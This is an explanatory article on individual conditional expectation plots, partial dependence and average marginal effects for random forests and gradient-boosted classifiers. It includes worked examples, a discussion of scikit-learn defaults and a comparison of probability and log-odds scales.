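# Individual conditional expectation plots and averaged marginal effects for explaining tree-ensemble classifiers

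## What a tree-ensemble classifier computes and what we ask of it

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and average marginal effects describe how a predictive model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. An ICE plot has one curve for each instance, which is a single case such as a patient or a loan applicant. Each curve shows the model's prediction for that instance as one feature (an input variable) varies and the others stay at the instance's own values. A marginal effect is the change in one instance's prediction when one feature changes, and the average marginal effect is the mean of these changes over a dataset.

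Individual conditional expectation plots and averaged marginal effects both compare a model's outputs as its inputs are altered, so they work on almost any model without access to its inner workings. They are most useful for models with no readable formula. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, are a standard example. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) describes the two main families, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, as strong predictors on tabular data whose large collections of trees are hard to inspect directly.

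### A single decision tree

A decision tree is a nested set of if-then rules. At each split, a rule compares one feature with a threshold and sends the instance left or right, until the instance reaches an end point called a leaf. *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example that classifies iris flowers by petal width. The tree assigns flowers with petals up to 0.80 cm wide to class 0, those with wider petals up to 1.75 cm to class 1, and the rest to class 2.

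Every instance that reaches a given leaf receives the same output. In a classification tree that output is the share of each class among the training instances in the leaf. If 40 training patients end in a leaf and 30 of them have the disease, the tree assigns a probability of 0.75 to every later patient who lands there. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes the whole tree as a sum over its leaves:

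h(x) = Σⱼ bⱼ · 1(x ∈ Rⱼ)

Here Rⱼ is the region of feature values that leads to leaf j, bⱼ is the constant stored in that leaf, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The regions partition the feature space, so exactly one indicator equals one for any x.

As a function of one feature, a tree's output is a step function. In the iris tree, petal widths of 0.9 cm and 1.7 cm give identical outputs, while 1.75 cm and 1.76 cm give different ones. A deeper tree has more steps, each still flat. The training data determine where the steps fall, because the usual algorithm tries thresholds midway between neighbouring observed values and keeps the one that best separates the classes. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can therefore produce a completely different tree. Past the outermost threshold the output stays constant,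 so trees extrapolate trends poorly.

### Forests and boosting

A random forest reduces this instability by averaging. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a bootstrap sample (training instances drawn with replacement) and let each split choose only from a small random selection of features. Each tree then cast one vote for a class. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the estimated error rate was 19.8% for the individual trees and 3.5% for the forest.

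Current software often replaces the votes with probabilities. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes a forest that averages the class shares from the leaves:

p(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ pₖ(x)

K is the number of trees, and pₖ(x) is the share of the positive class in the leaf that x reaches in tree k. Suppose three trees return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Averaging gives a probability of 0.6, while voting gives two votes out of three for the positive class. If a change in one feature moves the third tree's output from 0.3 to 0.45, the average rises to 0.65 but the vote count stays the same. An analyst who wants to measure small changes in prediction therefore needs to know which rule the software applies. The two rules agree when the trees are so deep that every leaf contains a single class, because every share is then zero or one.

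Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. The leaves hold scores instead of class shares. A sum of scores can be any real number, but a probability has to lie between zero and one, so boosted classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)): a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have log-odds of about −1.39 and +1.39. The logistic function reverses the conversion. Together the two steps are:

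F(x) = F₀ + ν · Σₘ hₘ(x)

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

The starting value F₀ is the log-odds of the positive class in the training data, hₘ(x) is the score from tree m, and ν is the learning rate, a number such as 0.1 that shrinks each tree's contribution.

To see how the scores are calculated, suppose 20% of the patients in a training set have the disease, so every patient starts at a probability of 0.2. The first tree's splits are chosen to predict the residuals, which are each patient's label (one or zero) minus the current probability. If ten patients land in one leaf and five of them have the disease, their residuals sum to 5 − 2 = 3. The standard formula divides this by the sum of p(1 − p) over the same patients, here 1.6, which gives a leaf score of about 1.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ten patients move up by 0.19 on the log-odds scale, which raises their probability from 0.20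 to 0.23. Hundreds of further trees make similar small corrections.

In the original paper, Friedman defined F as half the log-odds, so the conversion to a probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2F)) and the leaf scores are half the size of those in scikit-learn. With three or more classes, the software grows a separate tree for each class at every round and converts the classes' summed scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which generalises the logistic function.

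An average or sum of step functions is also a step function. Passing the sum through the logistic function changes the heights of the steps but not their positions. With hundreds of trees, the steps become small and numerous, so a plot of the prediction may look smooth, but at any point the function either is flat or jumps.

### Interaction, additivity and the missing coefficient

How a feature affects a prediction may depend on the other features. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, state the case in which it does not:

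f(x) = g(x₁) + h(x₂, …, xₙ)

A model of this form is additive in x₁, so moving x₁ from a to b changes the output by g(b) − g(a) for every instance. If the model can't be written this way, x₁ interacts with at least one other feature. Trees produce interactions easily. For example, a tree might predict a risk of 0.7 for patients who are over 60 and have a blood pressure above 140, and 0.2 for everyone else. Raising blood pressure from 130 to 150 then adds 0.5 to the predicted risk of a 70-year-old and nothing to that of a 50-year-old.

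Friedman showed that a tree with J leaves can combine at most J − 1 features, and that adding trees together does not raise this limit. A boosted ensemble of two-leaf trees is therefore additive on the log-odds scale, though the logistic function makes its probabilities non-additive. Friedman also compared tree sizes in a simulation with 100 randomly generated target functions and a numerical outcome. On average, errors were 23.2% above the best result for each target with two-leaf trees, 16.4% with three-leaf trees and 2.4% with six-leaf trees. Two-leaf trees still gave the most accurate fit for eight of the 100 functions, presumably those with little interaction. These results show why practitioners seldom restrict themselves to additive ensembles, but not how common interactions are in real data, because the simulation deliberately favoured low-order interactions. Random forests usually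 consist of deep trees, so the limit has little effect on them.

In a linear regression without interactions, by contrast, the coefficient βⱼ is the change in the prediction for a one-unit increase in feature j, for everyone and at every starting value. Even in logistic regression, the coefficients describe changes in log-odds and, as *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) points out, are not direct effects on the predicted risk.

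A tree ensemble has no such coefficient on any scale. A boosted model with 100 trees of depth three contains up to 700 splits. With ten features, that is an average of up to 70 splits per feature, and a split deep in a tree affects only the instances that reach it. Raising blood pressure by ten units may move one patient across four of those thresholds and another across none. To find the effect for a given patient, we have to compute the predictions before and after the change and subtract.

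Software reports feature importance scores, which rank features by how much their splits improve the fit. These scores have no sign, so a high score for blood pressure doesn't show whether higher pressure raises or lowers the predicted risk. Obregon replaces the ensemble with a small set of if-then rules that approximates it. The rules are readable, but they are a second model that can disagree with the ensemble. ICE plots and marginal effects avoid this problem because the analyst computes them from the ensemble's predictions.

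### Where the methods come from

The paper in which Friedman introduced gradient boosting also describes partial dependence, the forerunner of the ICE plot. Partial dependence sets one feature to the same value for all training instances, averages the predictions, and repeats this over a range of values. Friedman called the average a useful summary if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and suggested checking this by drawing the unaveraged curves for a few randomly selected instances.

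Goldstein and colleagues made that check the main display. They named the individual curves, drew one for every instance, and released R software for drawing them. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2015.

Marginal effects come from applied statistics, where researchers needed them to interpret logistic regression long before tree ensembles became common. A medical researcher may want to know how much ten extra years of age add to the risk of a disease, but a logistic regression coefficient gives the change in log-odds. The `margins` command in Stata, a statistics package, made the calculation routine; Scholbeck and colleagues trace it to work by Bartus in 2005. An analyst may define the effect as the slope of the prediction or as the difference in the prediction after a stated change in a feature, and the choice matters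 a great deal for trees. Scholbeck and colleagues adapted the second definition to machine learning models in general.

"Marginal" has two unrelated meanings that are easy to confuse. In "marginal effect", as in the economists' term "marginal cost", it refers to the change that accompanies a small increase in something. A marginal distribution is the distribution of some variables, ignoring the values of the rest. Both meanings come up in discussions of partial dependence, because Friedman's method averages over the marginal distribution of the other features, and some authors say a partial dependence plot shows a feature's "marginal effect". In this subject, "marginal effect" properly refers to the change in an instance's prediction.

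### The model and the population

A plot or an average computed from a tree ensemble can answer two different questions. The first is what the fitted model returns when blood pressure rises and the other inputs stay fixed. The second is whether people with higher blood pressure in the population from which the data came really have a higher risk, other things being equal. Goldstein and colleagues call these two mindsets. Someone who will use the model for decisions has reason to care about every bend in its curves, since the bends determine future predictions. Someone who wants to learn about the disease has to ask whether a bend reflects the process that generated the data or only the sample and the algorithm.

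The first question has an exact answer because the analyst can evaluate the fitted function anywhere. The second, about the underlying relationship, requires further evidence. Friedman presented such tools as informative about that relationship only to the extent that the fitted function reflects the true one, at least qualitatively.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a medical tutorial, mostly addresses the first question. It fits a random forest to 1,189 heart disease records with 11 features and draws ICE plots for four of the features. For ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram that exercise can cause, the average curve rises steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off at a predicted risk of about 0.7. The individual curves diverge around zero, where some are U-shaped and others move in only one direction, which the average conceals.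 Because its aim is to teach the methods, the tutorial holds back no data for testing. It warns that differences between curves can come from noise or from overfitting, where the model fits accidents of its training sample. The plots describe that forest accurately, but how far they hold for other patients is unknown.

A held-out test set can show whether a model's predictions carry over to new patients from the same population, but not whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. The association was in the data because such patients typically received more aggressive care. An ICE plot of that model would correctly show predicted risk falling when asthma goes from absent to present, but a hospital that treated asthma patients less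 urgently because of the curve would put them in danger.

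## Building ICE curves and their average

Some of the choices an analyst makes when drawing an ICE plot change how the plot looks. Software often chooses the method for averaging the curves, and that choice can change the resulting values.

### One curve at a time

Let x be the feature of interest and z the other features. For instance i, with observed values (xᵢ, zᵢ), the ICE curve is

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ)

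Here f is the fitted model's prediction, and v is any value that the analyst puts in place of xᵢ. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call a single line of this kind a ceteris paribus curve, after the Latin for "other things being equal", and describe an ICE plot as a collection of them. The steps are:

1. Choose the feature and a grid of values for it.
2. Copy one instance as many times as there are grid values.
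3. Overwrite the feature in each copy with one of the grid values, leaving the other features alone.
4. Run the model on the copies.
5. Plot the predictions against the grid values and join the points.
6. Mark the point at the instance's observed value.
7. Repeat for the other instances.

A forest that averages two trees is enough to show the arithmetic. Tree A returns 0.2 if x is below 3 and 0.6 otherwise. Tree B splits first on z, which is either 0 or 1. If z = 0, it returns 0.2 when x is below 5 and 0.8 otherwise. If z = 1, these two values are swapped. The feature x runs from 0 to 10, and the data are four instances (x, z): (2, 0), (6, 0), (4, 1) and (8, 1).

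For the instance (2, 0) and the grid 1, 4, 7, the three copies are (1, 0), (4, 0) and (7, 0). At x = 1 both trees return 0.2, so the forest does too. At x = 4 Tree A returns 0.6 and Tree B still returns 0.2, so the forest returns their average, 0.4. At x = 7 the trees return 0.6 and 0.8, which average to 0.7. The same calculation for an instance with z = 1 completes the table.

| | x = 1 | x = 4 | x = 7 |
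|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tree B, z = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tree B, z = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Forest, z = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Forest, z = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The four instances produce only two distinct lines because instances with the same z have the same curve. Instances on the same line differ only in the position of their marks. On the z = 0 line, one mark is at x = 2 (prediction 0.2) and the other at x = 6 (prediction 0.7). With a dozen other features instead of one, nearly every instance has its own line.

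The marks also show how much of each curve corresponds to real data. Goldstein and colleagues point out that only the observed point on a curve is certain to be a combination of feature values in the training data, and they treat every other point as an extrapolation. Some extrapolations are harmless. For example, the curve for (2, 0) reaches 0.7 on the right of the plot, where the data include the instance (6, 0). Other points may be combinations that never occur.

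### The grid and the cost

With n instances and a grid of G values, one ICE plot takes n × G predictions. The algorithm that Goldstein and colleagues published uses every observed value of the feature as a grid point, so G equals n and the plot takes n² predictions. For the 1,189 heart disease records in the medical tutorial by Padmanabhan and colleagues, that would be about 1.4 million predictions per feature. A grid of 100 values reduces the number to 118,900. Each prediction passes through every tree, so a forest of 500 trees still needs about 59 million root-to-leaf traversals.

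A shorter grid can have equal spacing or follow the quantiles of the feature, which place the same share of the data between each pair of neighbouring grid points. The two differ most for skewed features. Suppose incomes in a dataset range from 0 to 1,000,000 and 90% of them are below 100,000. An equally spaced grid of 20 points has only two points below 100,000, so it misses almost all the detail in the range where most people are. A quantile grid has about 18 points there but shows little of the curve at high incomes. Using all the observed values is the limiting case of the quantile grid.

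Along one feature, a tree ensemble's prediction can change only at a threshold that some tree uses for that feature, so one grid point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, plus one beyond each end, recovers the whole curve. The two-tree forest has thresholds on x at 3 and 5, so the grid 1, 4, 7 misses nothing. A grid of 1, 7 and 9 would miss the step between 3 and 5. The z = 1 curve would then read 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, and the plot would not show that the prediction reaches 0.7 in between. A large ensemble may have hundreds of thresholds for one feature. A grid of all the training values is then a good substitute, because it can miss only steps that contain no training value.

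Joining the points with straight lines creates a smaller distortion. On the z = 0 curve, a line from 0.4 at x = 4 to 0.7 at x = 7 passes through 0.5 at x = 5, but the forest returns 0.7 there. The true curve is flat on both sides of a jump at x = 5. A finer grid makes the false sloped segments shorter and steeper but doesn't remove them.

The flat stretches also appear with larger models. R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves*, a guide to the R package pdp, fits a forest of 250 trees to house values in Boston census tracts and varies the average number of rooms. The grid starts at 3.561 rooms and rises in steps of about 0.104. For the first tract, the forest predicts 24.08488 at each of the first six grid values, a range of about half a room.

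### Centring and colour

When instances differ in their other features, their curves often start at very different heights, and it becomes hard to see whether the curves have the same shape. Centring removes the differences in height. The analyst chooses a reference value v* and subtracts each curve's own prediction at that value:

cICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ) − f(v*, zᵢ)

Every centred curve is zero at v*. Goldstein and colleagues found that setting v* to the smallest or largest observed value gives the most readable plots. Asashiba and colleagues describe the minimum as the typical choice.

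In the two-tree forest, centring at x = 1 turns the z = 0 curve into 0, 0.2, 0.5 and the z = 1 curve into 0, 0.2, −0.1. The curves now coincide until x = 5 and separate after it. In the original plot they began 0.3 apart and crossed, which hid that the step at 3 has the same size for every instance. Centring at x = 7 gives −0.5, −0.3, 0 and 0.1, 0.3, 0, so the curves coincide on the right and are 0.6 apart everywhere below 5. The forest is the same, but a reader could easily conclude from this plot that x and z interact at low values of x. The gap between two centred curves at a point is the difference in their total change from the reference value, so it shows only that an interaction lies somewhere between that point and the reference value. To locate the interaction, the reader has to find where the gap opens. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the derivative of each curve for this purpose.

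Centring discards the level of the prediction. A patient whose risk rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and one whose risk rises from 0.50 to 0.60 can have the same centred curve, though a doctor may treat the two cases very differently. The uncentred plot is therefore useful as well.

Colouring the curves by a second feature can help explain why they separate. Each category of a categorical feature has its own colour, while a continuous feature is shaded from light for low values to dark for high ones. In the two-tree forest, colouring by z sorts the curves perfectly, because z is the only feature that interacts with x.

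Goldstein and colleagues applied both techniques to a random forest that predicts the median house price in Boston census tracts, varying the average age of the houses. After centring at the lowest age, the predictions rose with age for some tracts and fell for others. These differences reached about 14% of the range of prices in the data. They then coloured the curves red for tracts with more rooms than the median and blue for the rest. Predictions generally rose with age in the red tracts and fell in the blue ones.

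An analyst can see such a pattern only for the features they try. The R guide notes that, for a similar forest, the centred curves for the number of rooms diverge above roughly 6.5 rooms, and concludes that the number of rooms interacts with at least one other feature, but the plot alone does not identify which one. Even a clear colour pattern may come from a third feature that is correlated with the one in the legend, since tracts with large houses also differ from other tracts in other ways.

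### Partial dependence as the mean of the curves

Partial dependence at a value v is the mean height of the ICE curves at v:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

In the two-tree forest, two ICE curves are at 0.2 and two at 0.5 when x = 1, so their mean is 0.35. At x = 4 the mean of 0.4 and 0.7 is 0.55, and at x = 7 the mean of 0.7 and 0.4 is also 0.55. The average curve is flat from 4 to 7 because a rise of 0.3 for half the instances cancels a fall of 0.3 for the other half. This average is the partial dependence curve, so computing it from existing ICE curves requires no further predictions.

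An ICE curve depends on the model and one instance, whereas partial dependence also depends on the mix of instances in the dataset. If three of the four instances had z = 1 instead of two, the forest and both ICE curves would stay the same, but the average would become 0.425, 0.625, 0.475 and would now decrease between 4 and 7. Two hospitals that use the same model can therefore get different partial dependence plots because their patients differ. The mean over a dataset estimates partial dependence for the population the dataset came from.

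A random forest's partial dependence is the same whether we average over instances or trees first. Averaged over the four instances, Tree A gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and Tree B gives 0.5 at every value of x. The mean of the two trees is 0.35, 0.55, 0.55, as before. Software can therefore compute partial dependence separately for each tree and combine the results afterwards. In a boosted classifier, this works on the log-odds scale, where the trees add up. It does not work for probabilities, because the model applies the logistic function after summing the trees, and averaging the outputs of a curved function generally gives a different result from applying the function to the average input.

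### A shortcut through the trees

Direct averaging repeats a lot of work. For each grid value, it sends every row of the dataset through every tree, although many rows end in the same leaves. Friedman's 2001 paper includes a faster method, which takes the average from the tree itself. scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page of the library's user guide, describes it as a weighted tree traversal. To find the average at x = v, the algorithm starts at the root and works downwards:

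- At a split on x, it follows the branch to which v belongs.
- At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches. It weights each branch by the fraction of the node's training rows that went that way.
- At the end, it multiplies the value of each leaf it has reached by that leaf's weight and adds up the products.

Suppose the four instances are the training data for Tree B. Its root splits on z, and half the rows go each way. For x = 7, the algorithm follows both branches with a weight of 0.5 each, takes the right-hand leaf on each side and gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Tree A has no split on z, so it returns 0.6. The forest's average is 0.55, which equals the mean of the ICE curves.

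The algorithm can take much less computation than direct averaging. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so the algorithm visits at most 32 of them for each grid value. Direct averaging over 10,000 rows traverses the tree 10,000 times per grid value, with up to five splits each time.

Weighted traversal computes the average curve directly, so it can't produce ICE curves. The ICE curve for the instance (2, 0) requires following only the z = 0 branch at the root of Tree B, but weighted traversal follows both branches and takes a weighted average of their outputs.

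### When the shortcut gives a different average

The two methods agreed in the example because Tree B splits on z at its root, where the branch fractions describe the whole dataset. At lower nodes, the fractions describe only the rows that reach the node, and they can be very different from the overall fractions if an earlier split was on x.

A training set has ten rows, five with z = 1 and five with z = 0. A single tree splits first on x at 5, with five rows on each side. Four of the five rows on the right have z = 1. The right-hand branch then splits on z, with a leaf value of 0.9 for z = 1 and 0.1 for z = 0. What is the partial dependence at x = 7?

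Direct averaging sets x = 7 in all ten rows. Five rows have z = 1 and get 0.9, and five have z = 0 and get 0.1, so the mean is 0.5. The weighted traversal goes right at the first split and then weights the two leaves by the fractions of rows on that side, 4/5 and 1/5, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

By the definition of partial dependence, the correct answer is 0.5. The shortcut gives 0.74, the mean prediction for the five rows that actually have x above 5. Most of these rows have z = 1, which raises the prediction, so the shortcut attributes part of z's effect to x.

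There is a case for 0.74. Direct averaging moves four rows with z = 0 from the left side to x = 7, although only one row with z = 0 is on the right side. According to the user guide, the two methods are likely to disagree when features are correlated, because they treat such unlikely rows differently. Someone who distrusts predictions for these rows might prefer a method that gives them less weight.

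However, the weight depends on how the tree is built. If we rebuild the tree with z at the root and x below it, keeping every prediction the same, the shortcut gives a different result. Half the rows at the root have z = 1, so the result is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 instead of 0.74. The shortcut therefore does not reliably compute either partial dependence or the mean for rows that actually have a high x.

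Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. Their example has 2,500 rows, two correlated features and two trees with identical leaves. One tree splits on x₁ first and the other on x₂ first. For the instance in the example, the partial dependence of x₁ is −0.5. The weighted traversal returns 5 for the tree that splits on x₁ first and −0.5 for the other.

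The error also affects SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. SHAP computes these contributions from partial dependence values, and its fast "path-dependent" version for trees uses the same branch fractions as the shortcut. In the example, the correct contribution of x₁ is 1.5, but the path-dependent version gives 4.25 for one tree and −1.25 for the other because their splits are in a different order.

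More data does not solve the problem, because the estimator is inconsistent. For the tree whose first split is on x₁, the result approaches 4.25 instead of 1.5 as the number of rows grows. When the features are independent, the fractions at each node approach the overall fractions and the problem disappears in the limit. But even with independent features, Liu and colleagues found the path-dependent version less accurate in simulations, because nodes deep in a tree contain few rows from which to estimate the fractions.

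### FastPD

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, FastPD, also works inside the trees but computes the same average as direct averaging. It relies on the fact that the partial dependence of one tree is a sum over its leaves:

PD(v) = Σⱼ bⱼ · 1(v fits leaf j) · (share of all rows whose z fits leaf j)

A value fits a leaf if it satisfies the conditions on that feature on the path to it. The shortcut gets the last factor wrong because it uses shares of the rows that reached a node instead of shares of all rows. FastPD first passes the data through the tree once. At each leaf, it stores the list of rows that would have arrived there if the tree had ignored its splits on x, and it does the same for every other combination of features on the path. In the ten-row example, ignoring the split on x sends five rows to the 0.9 leaf and five to the 0.1 leaf, which gives the correct 0.5. Computing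 a new point then only requires looking up the lengths of the lists.

Liu and colleagues compare how much computation six methods need for a single tree. Direct averaging and Friedman's weighted traversal compute partial dependence for every subset of features. Three others compute only SHAP values: path-dependent TreeSHAP, the slower "interventional" TreeSHAP, which averages over actual rows, and a 2023 algorithm by Zern and colleagues. In the table, nₑ counts the points to explain and n_b the background rows, which are the rows averaged over. The dataset has d features, and the tree uses F of them in its splits. The tree's depth is D, and one prediction takes R operations.

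| Method | Cost grows with | Partial dependence? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | R · 2^d · nₑ · n_b | Yes | Consistent |
| Friedman's weighted traversal | 2^d · 2^D · nₑ | Approximate | Inconsistent if features are correlated |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | D² · 2^D · nₑ | No | Inconsistent if features are correlated |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | D · 2^D · nₑ · n_b | No | Consistent, but the software uses at most 100 background rows |
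| Zern and colleagues | 2^D · n_b + 3^D · D · nₑ | No | Consistent |
| FastPD | 2^(D+F) · (nₑ + n_b) | Yes | Consistent |

The computation for direct averaging grows with nₑ · n_b and that for FastPD with nₑ + n_b, so doubling both numbers quadruples the first and doubles the second. Liu and colleagues timed the methods on a boosted model with seven features and 20 trees of depth five, using the same rows as background and as points to explain. With 1,000 rows, direct averaging took 217 seconds and FastPD less than 0.2 seconds. With 8,000 rows, direct averaging took 13,722 seconds, nearly four hours, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds. The methods ran in different programming languages, which may explain part of the gap, but not why direct averaging's time grew about 63-fold and FastPD's about eightfold or less.

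These timings cover all 128 subsets of the seven features at 8,000 points. An ordinary partial dependence plot needs one subset and perhaps 100 grid values, about 10,000 times less work, so direct averaging would take a second or two at the same speed. Direct averaging is therefore usually fast enough for a single plot, and FastPD is most useful when an analyst wants every interaction or has a very large dataset. FastPD is unsuitable for deep trees because of the factor 2^(D+F), which is 1,024 at depth five with five features but about a billion at depth 20 with ten features. This makes it much better suited to boosted ensembles, which usually have shallow trees, than to random forests. It also uses memory to store the lists at each leaf.

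Liu and colleagues tested how much the inconsistency matters in practice by fitting boosted models to 96 regression and classification datasets. They split each model into main effects and interactions, and measured the importance of each component by its average absolute size. In 33 of the datasets, the weighted traversal's importance for at least one leading component differed from FastPD's by more than 30%. Importance scores don't measure the shape of a curve, so these results do not show how often a partial dependence plot would mislead. They did compare shapes in one case, using census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. FastPD found that the interaction between age and family role raised the model's output slightly for husbands of prime working age and was about zero or slightly negative for wives, while the weighted traversal put it at zero for both.

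In the same comparison, with 50 background rows, FastPD's importance scores differed by more than 30% from its full-data scores in 18 of the 96 datasets. With 100 rows, they differed by that much in nine. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the curve with 100 rows and again with 200, then using more if the two differ noticeably. The same check works for direct averaging.

### What scikit-learn draws by default

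Most analysts leave the choice between these methods to their software. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* function, the grid by default has 100 equally spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. If the feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, the grid uses those instead. For most continuous features, the plot therefore omits the lowest and highest 5% of the data, and an analyst interested in extreme values has to widen the range.

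By default, scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* plots only the uncentred average and marks the feature's deciles on the horizontal axis. If the analyst asks for ICE curves, it draws at most 1,000, chosen at random, but still averages over the full dataset. Centring sets each curve to zero at the first grid value, which for most continuous features is the 5th percentile rather than the minimum.

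The library can compute the average by direct averaging (the "brute" method) or by weighted traversal (the "recursion" method). By default, it uses the traversal for models that support it. These include both of its boosted classifiers and its random forest regressor, but not its random forest classifier. The traversal could also work on a forest classifier that averages probabilities, as the two-tree forest showed, but the library does not offer this.

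The traversal always returns a classifier's decision function, which is the log-odds for a boosted model with two classes. Direct averaging uses probabilities if the model provides them. ICE curves require direct averaging, so adding them to a plot can change the scale of the average curve without a warning.

| Classifier | Average alone | Average with ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| `RandomForestClassifier` | Direct, probability | Direct, probability |
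| `HistGradientBoostingClassifier` | Traversal, log-odds | Direct, probability |
| `GradientBoostingClassifier` | Traversal, log-odds without the starting value | Direct, probability |

An example in the user guide computes the partial dependence of one feature in a boosted classifier, and the first value it returns is 2.466. This value is in log-odds and can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. A log-odds curve that runs from 0.1 to 0.9, however, would look like a plot of probabilities.

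For the older `GradientBoostingClassifier`, the traversal also leaves out the starting value F₀ of the boosted sum. If 20% of the training instances are positive, F₀ is about −1.39, so the whole curve is 1.39 too high, but its shape is unaffected. If the analyst has replaced the constant starting value with a separate model, the shape is wrong too, because the missing part differs from one instance to another. The newer `HistGradientBoostingClassifier` includes the starting value.

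The method also determines which rows enter the average. Direct averaging takes both the grid and the other feature values from the analyst's dataset, whereas the traversal takes only the grid from it and uses branch fractions from the training data. An analyst who passes a held-out test set to a function that uses the traversal may therefore believe the curve describes the test patients when it still averages over the training patients.

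scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the release notes from June, lists no change to any of these defaults. It does list a correction to the way `GradientBoostingClassifier` scores its splits, which had produced unexpected trees in some cases. The same code can therefore draw a different curve after an upgrade, because the model underneath has changed. Setting the method to "brute" for every plot puts the average on the probability scale whether or not the plot includes ICE curves, and makes it the mean of the curves over the dataset that the analyst supplied.

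## Probability or log-odds

A boosted classifier adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability, so an analyst can draw its ICE curves on either scale. The choice of scale may change whether a feature appears to interact with the others, and whether it appears to raise or lower the prediction on average.

### The same curves on two scales

Suppose a boosted model has the score

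F(x, z) = −2 + 2 · 1(x ≥ 5) + 3 · 1(z = 1)

The score contains no interaction between x and z. When x crosses 5, every instance gains 2 in log-odds.

| | x below 5 | x at least 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, z = 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Log-odds, z = 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Probability, z = 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| Probability, z = 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | +0.22 |

The centred ICE curves coincide in log-odds but spread apart in probability. Goldstein and colleagues treat parallel curves as a sign of an additive model, meaning additive on the scale of the plot's vertical axis.

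The curves fan out because the logistic function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A small change δ in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) · δ, which is 0.25δ at a probability of 0.5, 0.09δ at 0.9 and 0.01δ at 0.99. Instances with z = 1 start at 0.73, so their probability can rise by at most 0.27.

When a random forest averages probabilities, its log-odds plot can suggest an interaction that is absent from its probability plot. For example, a forest might have two trees with one split each. The first returns 0.2 if x is below 5 and 0.6 otherwise, and the second returns 0.1 if z = 0 and 0.9 if z = 1. Crossing x = 5 raises the forest's probability by 0.2 for either value of z, from 0.15 to 0.35 if z = 0 and from 0.55 to 0.75 if z = 1. In log-odds, the rise is 1.12 if z = 0 and 0.90 if z = 1.

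Some interactions appear on both scales. If one instance's curve rises between two values of x and another's falls, no change of scale can make the curves parallel.

### Why an average can change direction

The logistic function always turns a higher score into a higher probability, so each ICE curve rises and falls in the same places on both scales. An average can rise on one scale where it falls on the other, because the changes it combines have different relative sizes on the two scales.

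An analyst who reports only the sign of the average marginal effect can reach opposite conclusions in log-odds and in probability. Suppose a change in a feature moves half the instances from −4 to −2 in log-odds and the other half from 0 to −1.5. The average change in log-odds is +0.25. In probability, the first half gains 0.10 (from 0.02 to 0.12) and the second half loses 0.32 (from 0.50 to 0.18), so the average change is −0.11.

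Converting an average from one scale to the other does not give the average on the other scale. In the first example, with equal numbers in the two groups, the mean probability rises from 0.425 to 0.726. The log-odds of those two means differ by 1.28, although every instance gained 2. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), a paper on models of medical treatments, derives the gap for log odds ratios and finds that it remains even if the treatment has the same effect on everyone's log-odds. In that case, the average of the individual log odds ratios overstates the benefit of an effective treatment relative to the log odds ratio of the average risks. If the effect differs between people, the gap can go in either direction. Partial dependence curves in probability and in log-odds are therefore different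 summaries, and relabelling the axis does not turn one into the other.

### The dispute over interactions in logit models

Applied statisticians have argued about the same problem for logistic regression, which economists call the logit model. With two features and a product term, the model is

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

Researchers used to treat the sign and significance of β₁₂ as the answer to whether x₁ and x₂ interact. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, objected that the interaction in probability has a different size and may have the opposite sign. The formula appears in a follow-up article on Stata software by Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. The interaction is the rate at which the slope for x₁ changes with x₂:

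β₁₂ · p(1 − p) + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁) · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

If β₁₂ is zero, the second term remains, and when β₁ and β₂ are both positive, it is positive for predictions below 0.5 and negative for those above. For two binary features, the interaction is a difference of differences. In the first example above, it is 0.22 − 0.38 = −0.16, although the score has no product term.

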